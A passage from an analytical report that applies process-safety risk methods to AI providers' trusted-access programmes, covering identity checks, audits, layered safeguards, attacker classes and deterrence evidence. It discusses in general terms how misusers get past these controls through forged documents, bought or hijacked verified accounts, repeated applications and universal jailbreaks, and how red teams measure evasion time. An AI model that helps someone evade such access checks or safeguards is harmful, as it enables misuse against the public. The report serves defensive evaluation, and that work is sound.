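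Anthropic's programme also combines software controls with statements that it accepts from the customer. The Claude Console, where business customers manage their use of the models, counts the approved users. If a customer exceeds the limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number comes down. The software also checks API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs. Defense Access currently requires keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will not allow API keys. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn API keys off.

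Other conditions rely on attestation, a formal statement by the customer. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants to attest that they carry out background checks, issue their own devices and control outgoing network traffic. A false statement is grounds for later action, but the Console cannot detect a skipped background check. Protection against the most common type of insider problem, an employee with valid access and bad intentions, therefore depends on customers attesting truthfully.

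As at OpenAI, the identity check covers the applicant, not each user. After approval, an administrator can add people without a new application, but for the two higher tiers those people must belong to the team named in the original application. On Team plans, which smaller organisations use, Defense Access is enabled automatically for everyone in the organisation.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas. An attacker who could defeat those safeguards would not need to pass a Mythos identity check. Admission control therefore protects only one of two routes to the same capability, and an analyst would need a separate scenario for the route through Fable.

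### Access for biologists

Trusted access for biology has developed similarly, but fewer details are public. In August 2026, Anthropic still kept researchers in biology and chemistry on its less capable Opus models. Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers might also help someone do harm. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was building a Mythos access programme for life scientists with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.

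Life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The Mythos 5.2 product page does not list the required documents, user limits or decision times for this programme, whereas the Cyber Verification Program publishes all three. Approval in one field does not carry over to the other. The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and the biology safeguards remain in force in every tier.

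The difference in detail makes it harder to quantify how much protection these checks add against biological weapons, one of the harms for which people most want a figure. A security researcher's claims can be checked against public records such as CVE credits and testing accreditations. For biology, an analyst would need to know what evidence of a laboratory, employer or project is accepted instead, and who confirms it.

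### Records an auditor would need

Auditing the access programmes would require evidence from several sources, some of them outside the provider, whereas an auditor of a relief valve can look at its test history.

| Condition | What holds it in place | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key for individual Blue members | OpenAI's software | Try to get in without one |
| Relaxed safeguards only for approved accounts | The provider's software | Send requests from an unapproved account |
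| User limits in the higher Claude tiers | Anthropic's software | Exceed the limit in a test organisation |
| Genuine identity or business | Persona and the provider's reviewers | Submit planted false applications |
| Background checks and company devices | The customer's statement | Inspect the customer's own records |
| Permission to test the target system | The customer's promise | Compare usage logs with the owner's written permission |
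| No resale | The customer's promise | Trace where requests originate |

The tests in the first three rows are cheap, and a provider could let an outsider repeat them after every software update. The tests in the remaining rows are slow and expensive, and for the last two rows even a thorough audit would cover only a sample of customers.

Some admissions figures are public. OpenAI mentioned thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, and Anthropic mentioned roughly 50 organisations and then about 150 more. Neither company's programme terms include how many applicants were refused or what share of false applicants the checks miss.

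A count of rejected applications is not enough to estimate the PFD. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them with harmful intentions, and the provider refuses 500. Those 500 could include 90 of the 100, which would mean a PFD of 0.1 for a single attempt, or they could all be honest applicants. Anthropic tells users that most failed identity checks are resolved by retaking the photo in better light or using a different document, so a raw count of failures would largely measure the quality of people's photographs. To estimate the PFD, someone has to submit applications known to be false and count how many get through.

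OpenAI has announced one failure, a technical fault in its verification process for individual Blue members. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected accounts, apologised, and asked those members to apply again. OpenAI does not say how many accounts were affected, how long the fault lasted or what it was. With those three facts, an analyst could have begun to estimate how often this part of the system fails. The removal suggests that some people had access without a valid check, though many of them may have been genuine. The episode also shows that OpenAI can withdraw access from a group of accounts once it has identified them.

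Re-verification is otherwise limited. OpenAI repeats the identity check when a member has lost approval because of account security, but its help pages set no regular interval for everyone else. Anthropic reserves the right to review access at any time but commits to no schedule. Plant operators would not keep counting a valve as protection if they had tested it only at installation. An identity check can also go out of date, because people change jobs and companies change owners without any change to the account.

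Logs are the remaining source of evidence. Mythos users must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The Cyber Verification Program also normally requires that staff be able to review automated warnings, which is why it is not yet generally available on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. Customers that are already exempt from data retention can keep the exemption for internal use. An auditor who came once a year would find about a month of ordinary traffic for most customers and none for the exempt ones. OpenAI treats zero data retention as a separate arrangement, and projects that have it are generally required to use a further monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, for GPT-6 Cyber.

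### Who checks the providers

The companies mostly write these conditions, apply them and judge the results themselves. OpenAI did give two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Such an evaluation helps show what an impostor would gain, but it doesn't measure how often impostors get in. The US government's part in reviewing Specialized Access comes closer to measuring that, though it concerns the smallest and most heavily vetted group of customers.

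In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that public bodies should take over more of this work. They say developers can assign their own models to tiers quickly, but without independent verification. Legal thresholds carry more authority but are slow and coarse. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Toh and Jain recommend that an independent body certify the tiers instead, using published criteria for the evidence and access conditions each tier requires. They also argue that existing rules mostly cover what developers must do as models become more capable, and do little to specify who may use them.

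The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists limiting access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure that a developer might adopt, but leaves the developer to decide what vetting means.

Toh and Jain's scheme is an untested design. An independent certifier would have as little failure data as everyone else, and could confirm that a provider has an identity check without learning how well it works. The certifier's main advantage would be the power to demand the records and submit false applications, if governments gave it that power.

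### Privacy and exclusion

TechRadar reported that some users worried about what would happen to their documents when Anthropic began identity checks. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems or train models on them. Anthropic staff can open the records on Persona's platform when needed, for instance to decide an appeal. Contracts limit Persona and other fraud-prevention partners to using the data for verification and fraud prevention, and Anthropic shares it with outsiders only where the law requires. Anthropic's help article gives no retention period and refers readers to the privacy policy.

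These assurances are also administrative controls. Users can't test them, just as Anthropic can't test a customer's background checks. Privacy also conflicts with auditing. An auditor checking whether Persona had accepted forged passports would need to see passports, or at least detailed records of the checks, and longer logs would expose more of the customers' confidential security work. For businesses, Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. That would ease the businesses' concern but could make it harder for an outsider to examine the logs.

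The other main objection is to the power AI companies gain. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in the industry, since these companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A hospital security team that fails to gain access may face attackers who have a comparable model from elsewhere. Smaller conditions also exclude people. Daybreak is not available in every region, and individual applicants need a paid plan and a hardware key. Anthropic's document rule rules out anyone whose only identification is digital or temporary. Customer support cannot override a Daybreak rejection or explain the checks behind it.

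OpenAI answered the charge in April, writing that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and offering objective criteria and automated checks instead. Anthropic directs independent researchers, volunteer software maintainers and bug bounty hunters to Defense Access, and its separate evidence rules for small testing firms serve a similar purpose.

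The current Daybreak terms fit poorly with OpenAI's stated principle. OpenAI weighs, among other factors, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An identity document can't show this, so somebody at OpenAI, or a system it has built, must judge it. A well-known security company will pass more easily than an unknown researcher of equal skill. Removing that judgement would make admission fairer and easier to audit, but it would also give impostors a fixed list of requirements to meet.

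## Risk models: where each measure enters the calculation

An identity check counts as a layer in a risk estimate only if the scenario starts when somebody decides to misuse a model. If the scenario starts with a harmful request, the check can only have made such requests rarer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not state in their programme terms what share of false applicants get past the check. Even if they published that figure, an analyst would still have to decide where to put it in the estimate.

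### Choosing the first event

Risk models for AI misuse have much the same structure as LOPA. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and multiplies four factors for each: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The product of the first two factors is the frequency of the initiating event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines these two factors into a single number of attempts per year.

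The choice of first event also decides where the other access measures enter the calculation.

| The scenario starts when | Usage policy | Identity check | Permission check for a restricted tier | Account ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides to seek the model's help | Frequency | Layer | Layer | Layer, if in time |
| A harmful request reaches the provider | Frequency | Frequency | Layer | Layer, if in time |
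| The restricted model gives a harmful answer | Frequency | Frequency | Frequency | Layer, if the person still needs more answers |

All three starting points should give the same estimate, provided the analyst changes the frequency to match. Suppose 100 people a year set out to misuse a model and the identity check lets in 20 of them. An analyst who starts from the decision to misuse the model calculates 100 × 0.2 = 20. An analyst who starts from the request uses 20 as the frequency and does not multiply by 0.2 again.

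Starting the calculation with the number of people who decide to misuse a model shows each measure's contribution, but nobody can observe that number, so it has to be estimated. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI helps attackers, the answers varied far more for numbers of attackers and attempts than for probabilities of success, partly because a probability can't exceed one. If the calculation starts later, the provider can count some of the events in its own logs, but the count already includes the effect of the identity check, which can no longer be seen separately.

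The analyst also has to use the same unit throughout the calculation. A single person may open ten accounts and send 500 requests, so a failure rate per application can't be combined with a frequency that counts people unless the analyst allows for repeated applications.

### Counting the same check twice

A misuse frequency measured on a live platform already includes the effect of the provider's policies and checks, because the people it counts ignored the usage policy and got past any check applied to them. An analyst who multiplies that frequency by the check's probability of failure on demand (PFD) counts the check twice. Crediting operator training on top of an error rate for trained operators is the same mistake.

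In the example above, 20 misusers a year get in. Suppose the provider detects half of them. An analyst who takes those 10 cases as the starting frequency and multiplies by 0.2 for the identity check gets 2 misusers a year, a tenth of the true number. Counting the identity check twice lowers the estimate by a factor of five, and omitting the undetected cases lowers it by another factor of two, so the platform looks safer than it is.

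The analyst could correct the records by dividing the 10 detected cases by 0.5 and then by 0.2, which gives the original 100. But this requires knowing the detection rate and the check's failure rate, and the failure rate is what the analyst wanted to find out.

A model can also take the frequency of attempts from data outside the platform. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of victims and on security spending, so it hardly depends on AI companies' access checks. The resulting frequency is less precise, however, because they get from the total to a number of attempts by dividing it among ten kinds of attack, using figures chosen to add up to $500 billion.

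### One failure rate per attacker class

A check that stops nearly every opportunist may stop hardly any state-linked group. To combine them, let *wᵢ* be the share of attempts that come from class *i*, and *pᵢ* the chance that an attempt from that class gets through. The chance that a randomly chosen attempt both comes from class *i* and gets through is *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*. Each attempt belongs to exactly one class, so these chances add up:

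PFD = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The figures in the following example are illustrative, not measured.

| Attacker class | Attempts | Chance of getting through | Expected number through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 80 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
| Organised criminals | 18 | 0.6 | 10.8 |
| State-linked groups | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| All | 100 | 0.207 | 20.7 |

The overall PFD of 0.207 is about twice the highest value that earns credit in LOPA. If only state-linked groups can cause the severe harm in question, the PFD for that scenario is much higher, at 0.95, because the other 98 attempts are irrelevant to it. A provider that halved the pass rate for opportunists would lower the overall PFD to 0.167 without changing the risk of the severe harm.

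If every class of attacker can do some damage, the analyst can weight the classes by the harm they would cause instead of by their number of attempts. Taking a similar approach, Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled to nation-state, and give each release condition a multiplier that compares its harm with the harm ordinary public access would allow. The multiplier is the product of four factors (who gets access, how much of the model's capability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often misuse goes undetected), plus an allowance for leaks.

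For trusted access, the access factor is set at 0.01 for the lowest tier of attackers and close to 1.00 for nation states, which can pose as legitimate users. The full multipliers are 0.001 and 0.090, so the remaining factors, such as monitoring, multiply to roughly 0.1 in both cases. On these figures, vetting reduces the risk from low-skilled attackers a hundredfold but hardly reduces the risk from nation states. The elevenfold reduction for nation states comes almost entirely from the remaining factors.

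With these multipliers, trusted access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an early Mythos model, lowers expected AI-enabled harm from $67.9 billion a year under public access to $0.32 billion, or 0.5 per cent of that amount. That would meet the 1.5 per cent target that Anterola and colleagues derive from a limit of $1 billion a year. Weighting by number of attempts would give about 0.1 per cent, because low-skilled attackers make nearly all the attempts and vetting stops most of them. For a scenario that only a nation state could carry out, the figure is 9 per cent.

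The paper presents these multipliers as its own assumptions and calls them audit targets. To replace them with measurements, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept false applicants, how often a photograph or mask fools the selfie test, and how often outsiders take over approved accounts or buy access indirectly.

Process engineers can apply LOPA separately to each initiating event when several could lead to the same accident, as *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes. An AI analyst can likewise assess each attacker class separately, with its own frequency and PFDs, and then add up the results.

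### Second tries

The PFDs in the table are for a single attempt. A person who makes *n* independent tries, each with a chance *p* of success, gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tries at 0.1 give about 0.65, as in the first section. If the opportunists in the example try once, the criminals five times and the state-linked groups ten times, the criminals' chance rises from 0.6 to 0.99 and the overall PFD from 0.207 to 0.278.

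Attempts are probably not independent, and assuming that they are can make the estimate too high or too low. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that the many copies of a computer worm usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they all do the same thing. Similarly, if someone keeps submitting the same forged passport to the same verification software, and the software always reaches the same verdict, the chance of success after ten attempts is still 0.1.

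An attacker who can reuse past successes does much better. If three layers each fail one time in ten, and the attacker has to beat all three at once in independent attempts, it takes 1,000 attempts on average. Lohn also considers an attacker who, after beating a layer once, can beat it every time. With n layers and a probability p of beating each one, the expected number of failures is then n(1 − p)/p, or 27 for these three layers. This case seems more realistic for access checks, because an applicant who has found a type of document that passes can use it again and concentrate on the next stage of the review.

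Those 27 failures matter to the attacker only if somebody might notice them. If each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of getting through all 27 unnoticed is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 per cent. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others would lower that figure to 16 per cent. Keeping three layers but raising the chance of detection at each failure from 5 to 20 per cent would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Against persistent attackers, a provider may therefore gain more by noticing suspicious applications than by adding another check.

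An attacker who is detected and banned may come back. If each failure has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, an attacker who can start again nine times has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding in at least one of the ten campaigns. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the chance of success falls to about 2 per cent. Lohn assumes that after each detection the defender finds and repairs everything the attacker had broken. A provider that closes an account without finding out how its owner passed the identity check has not made that repair, so the attacker's next campaign will be shorter.

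### Failures that layers share

Lohn concludes that a few more defences can offset an enormous increase in attacks. This holds only if the defences fail independently, but the access measures often rely on the same identity check. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, sets out what an analyst may claim when layers share a weakness. The proofs are about programs that scan requests for danger, but they apply to any set of layers that must all fail before harm occurs.

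If nothing is known about how the layers depend on each other, the chance that all of them fail is at most the failure rate of the best one. For three layers with a PFD of 0.1, that is 0.1, compared with 0.001 if they are fully independent. Between these cases, let γ (gamma) be the chance of an event that may defeat every layer at once, and suppose that the layers are otherwise independent. The joint PFD is then at most

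γ + (1 − γ) × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

Suppose that 5 per cent of attackers hold a hijacked account that has already passed verification. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, fifty times the figure for independent layers. Making each layer ten times better would lower the bound only to 0.050, while cutting the share of attackers with hijacked accounts from 5 to 1 per cent would lower it to 0.011. Eslamimehr concludes more generally that no number of extra layers can guarantee a joint failure rate below γ.

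Layers can also fail together simply because some attackers are better than others. Suppose the provider adds a second check with the same pass rates as in the table of attacker classes, and that the two checks are independent within each class. Multiplying the overall figures gives 0.207 × 0.207 = 0.043. The correct calculation squares each class's rate before adding:

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.18 × 0.6² + 0.02 × 0.95² = 0.091

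The true figure is about twice as high because the first check removes most of the opportunists, so the people who reach the second are more capable on average. This happens even if the checks share no database and no account has been hijacked. An analyst can avoid the error by doing the calculation separately for each class instead of multiplying averages.

### Safeguards that cost the attacker time

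So far, this report has treated a measure as either stopping an attempt or letting it through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that people can get around most safeguards if they spend long enough, and considers how many would give up first. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that the risk an AI assistant adds by helping novices cause large-scale harm does not exceed a set limit. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

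Experts on the threat supply most of the inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year, and *D*, the expected damage from a successful one
- *f(t)*, the distribution of how long novices are willing to keep going
- *p(t)*, the chance of success after time *t*, with no AI assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day to an assistant without safeguards

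The last input, *E(r)*, is the extra time needed to get *r* harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. The developer measures it by paying a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, to get a prepared set of requests past the safeguards. The developer adds a time penalty for each ban the testers would have received, because actually banning their accounts would slow the work. It sets the size of the penalty using a separate test of how long it takes to get around the identity check.

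The risk in each situation is the damage from successful attempts, averaged over how long people persist:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The added risk, or uplift, is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant. The safeguards enter through one further equation:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here p_with and p_without are the chances of success with and without safeguards on the assistant. A novice who needs 200 answers and asks for two a day would take 100 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 100 days, the novice's chance of success on day 200 is the same as it would have been on day 100 without them.

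The next table works through a case with invented figures in which safeguards double the time needed.

| How long the novice will persist | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with a safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 12 months | 5% | 4% | 30% | 15% |
| Successes per 100 attempts | | 0.45 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

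The assistant without safeguards adds 4.25 successes per 100 attempts, and the safeguarded one adds 1.05. Doubling the time cuts the added risk to about a quarter, which is useful but well short of the tenfold reduction LOPA requires of a layer. The most persistent 5 per cent of novices account for about a third of successes when there are no safeguards and half when there are.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution:

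- No novice succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent of each other.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
- Safeguards do not change which requests novices make, or in what order.
- Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more.

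With the number of attempts fixed, a usage policy cannot affect the result. If it deters anyone, the analyst has to lower *a* separately and give evidence for doing so. The fourth assumption is hard to reconcile with a novice who has $30,000 and could buy someone else's verified account instead of spending months on evasion. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by giving the red team a cash budget and letting experts adjust for illegal methods that testers cannot use.

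After release, the developer keeps testing and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month of a warning that the risk will exceed the limit. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer anything. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still had months of work ahead of them. Those three months are the maximum allowable response time for the whole system, but this limit applies only to slow harms. A month would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

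### Delay compared with pass-or-fail credit

A risk model can convert a check's pass rate into a delay. With the seven-day wait in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, a check that passes one false application in ten delays a persistent applicant by about nine weeks on average. That delay might discourage most opportunists, but a state-linked group could plan for it by applying nine weeks earlier.

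Lohn makes a similar distinction between a blockade, in which at least one defence has to hold, and a delay, in which the defences only have to slow attackers until somebody finds and removes them. To test a blockade, a tester counts how many false applicants get through. To test a delay, the tester measures how long they take to get through, and the analyst also needs to know how long real attackers would persist and how soon the provider would notice them. A safeguard that is very valuable against novices can therefore be worthless against a government.

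The time-based approach suits bans and repeated identity checks better, since these seldom stop a determined person for good. But its result depends on *f(t)*, the willingness to persist, which a developer can't learn from a paid red team. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to estimate it and call their version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Their model also covers only novices, so an analyst who applied its result to organised criminals would be assuming that they give up as soon as a lone amateur does.

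### The objection that attackers adapt

LOPA was designed for equipment that fails more or less at random. A relief valve sticks because of dirt or corrosion, and the analyst's estimate doesn't affect whether it does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that such estimates can mislead when the danger comes from people who study the defences. They imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. Any ranking the experts produce will be wrong, because the attacker always picks the middle one, given that the bottom two look unlikely to work and the defender has prepared for the top two.

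An average PFD can also understate the risk from an attacker who is willing to wait. An identity check might pass 5 per cent of false applicants for fifty weeks of the year and, because of a software fault, all of them for the other two. Its average PFD would be about 0.09, which is low enough to earn credit, but an attacker who waited for the fault would get in every time.

Brown and Cox also show that ignoring what attackers can find out leads to bad spending decisions. In their example, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one, which would save 900,000 lives if that attack succeeded, or partly against both, which would save 800,000 in either case. A conventional analysis assumes the attacker will choose B and puts all the protection there. If the attacker can find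 out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't, protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. Similarly, a provider that spends its whole budget on detecting forged passports may lead attackers to buy verified accounts instead.

Brown and Cox were answering *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, in which Ezell, Bennett and colleagues see no fundamental difference between probabilities for attackers and those for equipment, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, also defend the use of probability in security and find that some basic lessons from reliability engineering apply there. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) is closer to Brown and Cox, warning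 that threat, vulnerability and consequence depend on one another when the adversary is intelligent, because attackers look for places where defences are weak and the damage would be great.

The objection rules out calculating a single PFD for "the identity check" as an average over everyone and multiplying it by other averages. It is less damaging to an analysis that treats each attacker class separately and assumes that each takes its best available route. If organised criminals have a 10 per cent chance of getting through with a forged passport and a 60 per cent chance with a bought account, their PFD is 0.6, because they will buy the account. Better forgery detection would not change that figure. Publishing it also does little harm, since the calculation already assumes that the criminals know the weak point.

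The analyst may not know every route, but Brown and Cox's remedy helps. They recommend setting out the whole range of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the action whose worst case is least bad. For an access measure, this means using the highest plausible pass rate for each class. The rate for a state-linked group may be 1, in which case the measure gets no credit. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. But LOPA already involves this trade-off, since it assigns a default PFD of 0.1 to a relief valve with block valves.

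Where layers depend on each other, the analyst can replace the multiplication with an event tree, which follows each route separately and gives every step a probability that depends on the steps before it. Anterola and colleagues say a mature version of their model should do something similar, because the current one treats linked attacks as separate. In the hijacked-account example, the tree first divides attackers into the 5 per cent who hold such an account and the 95 per cent who do not. The first group passes the identity check and the tier review. If monitoring gets half of them banned in time, that branch contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The other branch contributes 0.95 × 0.001, for a total of about 0.026. This is half the earlier bound, and an auditor can see that nearly all of the remaining risk comes from hijacked accounts.

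An event tree still begins with an attempt, so it leaves out people who are deterred from making one. Brown and Cox note that deterrence has no role in risk assessment for safety systems but is important in security. In their example, an attacker who can research both A and B learns 28 per cent of the time that neither would work, and does not attack. Someone who reads that a provider requires a passport and a hardware key may also give up. Neither a log of refused applications nor a test with planted false applicants would show this effect. As with operator training, measuring deterrence requires comparing cases with and without the rule.

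## Studies of deterrence: whether usage policies reduce attempts

A usage policy can lower the estimated risk only by reducing the number of attempts. Criminologists have tested whether warnings and penalties reduce computer crime, and legal scholars have measured how many people read online terms. None of the experiments described here took place in an AI product, so their figures are only a rough guide to how large a policy's effect might be.

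### The chance of being caught

Deterrence theory goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria and distinguishes the certainty of a punishment from its severity. In his review of the evidence, *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, which draws on Nagin's work, adds that even very harsh punishment deters little if offenders think they are unlikely to be caught. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) identifies people's beliefs about their chance of being caught as the most important factor.

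Adding a threat of legal action to an AI provider's usage policy makes the penalty more severe but does not change the chance of being caught. Better monitoring would raise that chance, but it would deter only people who knew about it. Someone using a stolen account may expect the provider to find the account but not the thief, in which case the only penalty is losing access to another person's account.

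Deterrence research offers no general estimate of effect size that an analyst could apply to usage policies. The National Institute of Justice quotes Nagin's finding that the effects of threatened sanctions "range from none to seemingly very large". Tyler accepts that deterrence often works but reports that researchers consider it a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance.

### Few people read the terms

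A written threat can deter only people who know about it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read a small part of it at most. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found from similar data that displaying the agreement more prominently made little difference. The few people who read a licence were just as likely to buy the product whatever its terms.

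In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms of service would have taken an average adult 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 per cent agreed to them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and let the company share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98 per cent of participants missed these clauses.

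AI terms are probably no different. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined the terms of widely available tools and described them as "seldom read or understood by users". *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites research showing that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over the past two decades.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much the text of a policy can reduce attempts. If two in 1,000 would-be misusers read it and it dissuades both, the frequency of attempts is multiplied by 0.998. If 2 per cent read it closely enough to notice the relevant rule, as in the NameDrop experiment, the factor is 0.98. Both figures assume that the policy dissuades everyone who reads it, which is very generous.

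Anyone who asks an AI model for help with making nerve gas presumably knows that the provider forbids it, and would assume so even without a published policy, so the policy's text adds nothing. The text probably matters more in doubtful cases, such as when a security tester isn't sure whether the provider allows a particular technique. A clear policy may well stop the tester, but that doesn't reduce the number of attempts an analyst is counting, because the tester has no harmful purpose.

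### Warning banners on decoy computers

Researchers have also tested warnings that are hard to miss. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoy computers for intruders to break into, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. Only some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder was inside. The second experiment recorded 3,768 intrusions.

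The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but limit what they do to lower their risk. Maimon and colleagues also found that in repeated intrusions the effect was weaker on computers with a faster internet connection. If intruders valued those computers more, warnings may have the least effect on the most valuable targets, which would be a bad sign for the most capable AI models.

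Later experiments examined what intruders did once inside a system. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in which a surveillance message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first intrusions. *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017) describes a later experiment by Testa and colleagues, who varied both the banner and whether the intruder had administrator privileges. They recorded whether intruders looked around the system or tried to change who could open its files.

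An intruder sees this kind of banner only after breaking in, so these experiments cannot show whether a warning prevents a first attempt. The closest equivalent in an AI product would be a notice that appears after a filter has flagged a request. On this evidence, an analyst should not lower the estimated number of attempts because of such a notice. The notice might shorten each attempt, so that a misuser collects fewer answers before giving up. That would help if the harm requires hundreds of answers, but hardly at all if it requires three.

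### Police warnings to people buying cyberattacks

Better evidence on the number of attempts comes from the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined whether police action reduced the number of attacks. The main data came from decoy machines that attackers unknowingly used to bounce traffic at victims. The researchers checked these data against the running totals that booters publish on their websites.

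Collier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to weekly attack counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for steady growth and seasonal swings. They looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction and found five, each after a known event. The last column of the table shows each fall as a share of a year's attacks, assuming that attacks are otherwise spread evenly.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Share of a year's attacks |
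|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacker forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% |
| Sentencing linked to vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 1.4% |
| Police close the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 6.2% |
| FBI arrests and website seizures, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% |

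If all five had happened in one year without overlapping, they would have reduced that year's attacks by about 22 per cent. That is far less than the tenfold reduction required of a protection layer, even with arrests, court cases and website closures.

Even this figure may be too high as a measure of deterrence. Collier and colleagues looked for falls in attacks first and then for explanations, so the table leaves out police actions that had no visible effect. They found no consistent effect from highly publicised court cases. Some of the falls also had little to do with fear. The FBI's operation took seven booters offline at once, so some customers may have stopped only because they couldn't find a working one. After the Webstresser closure, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

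From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran a campaign that relied on warnings alone. It bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in the UK searched for booters, telling them that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where the adverts did not appear, after scaling both series to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the UK trend had a slope of 3.2 and the US trend 5.3. While the adverts ran, the US slope rose to 6.8 and the UK slope fell to −0.1. UK attacks stayed level until August, two months after the adverts ended, and then began to grow again.

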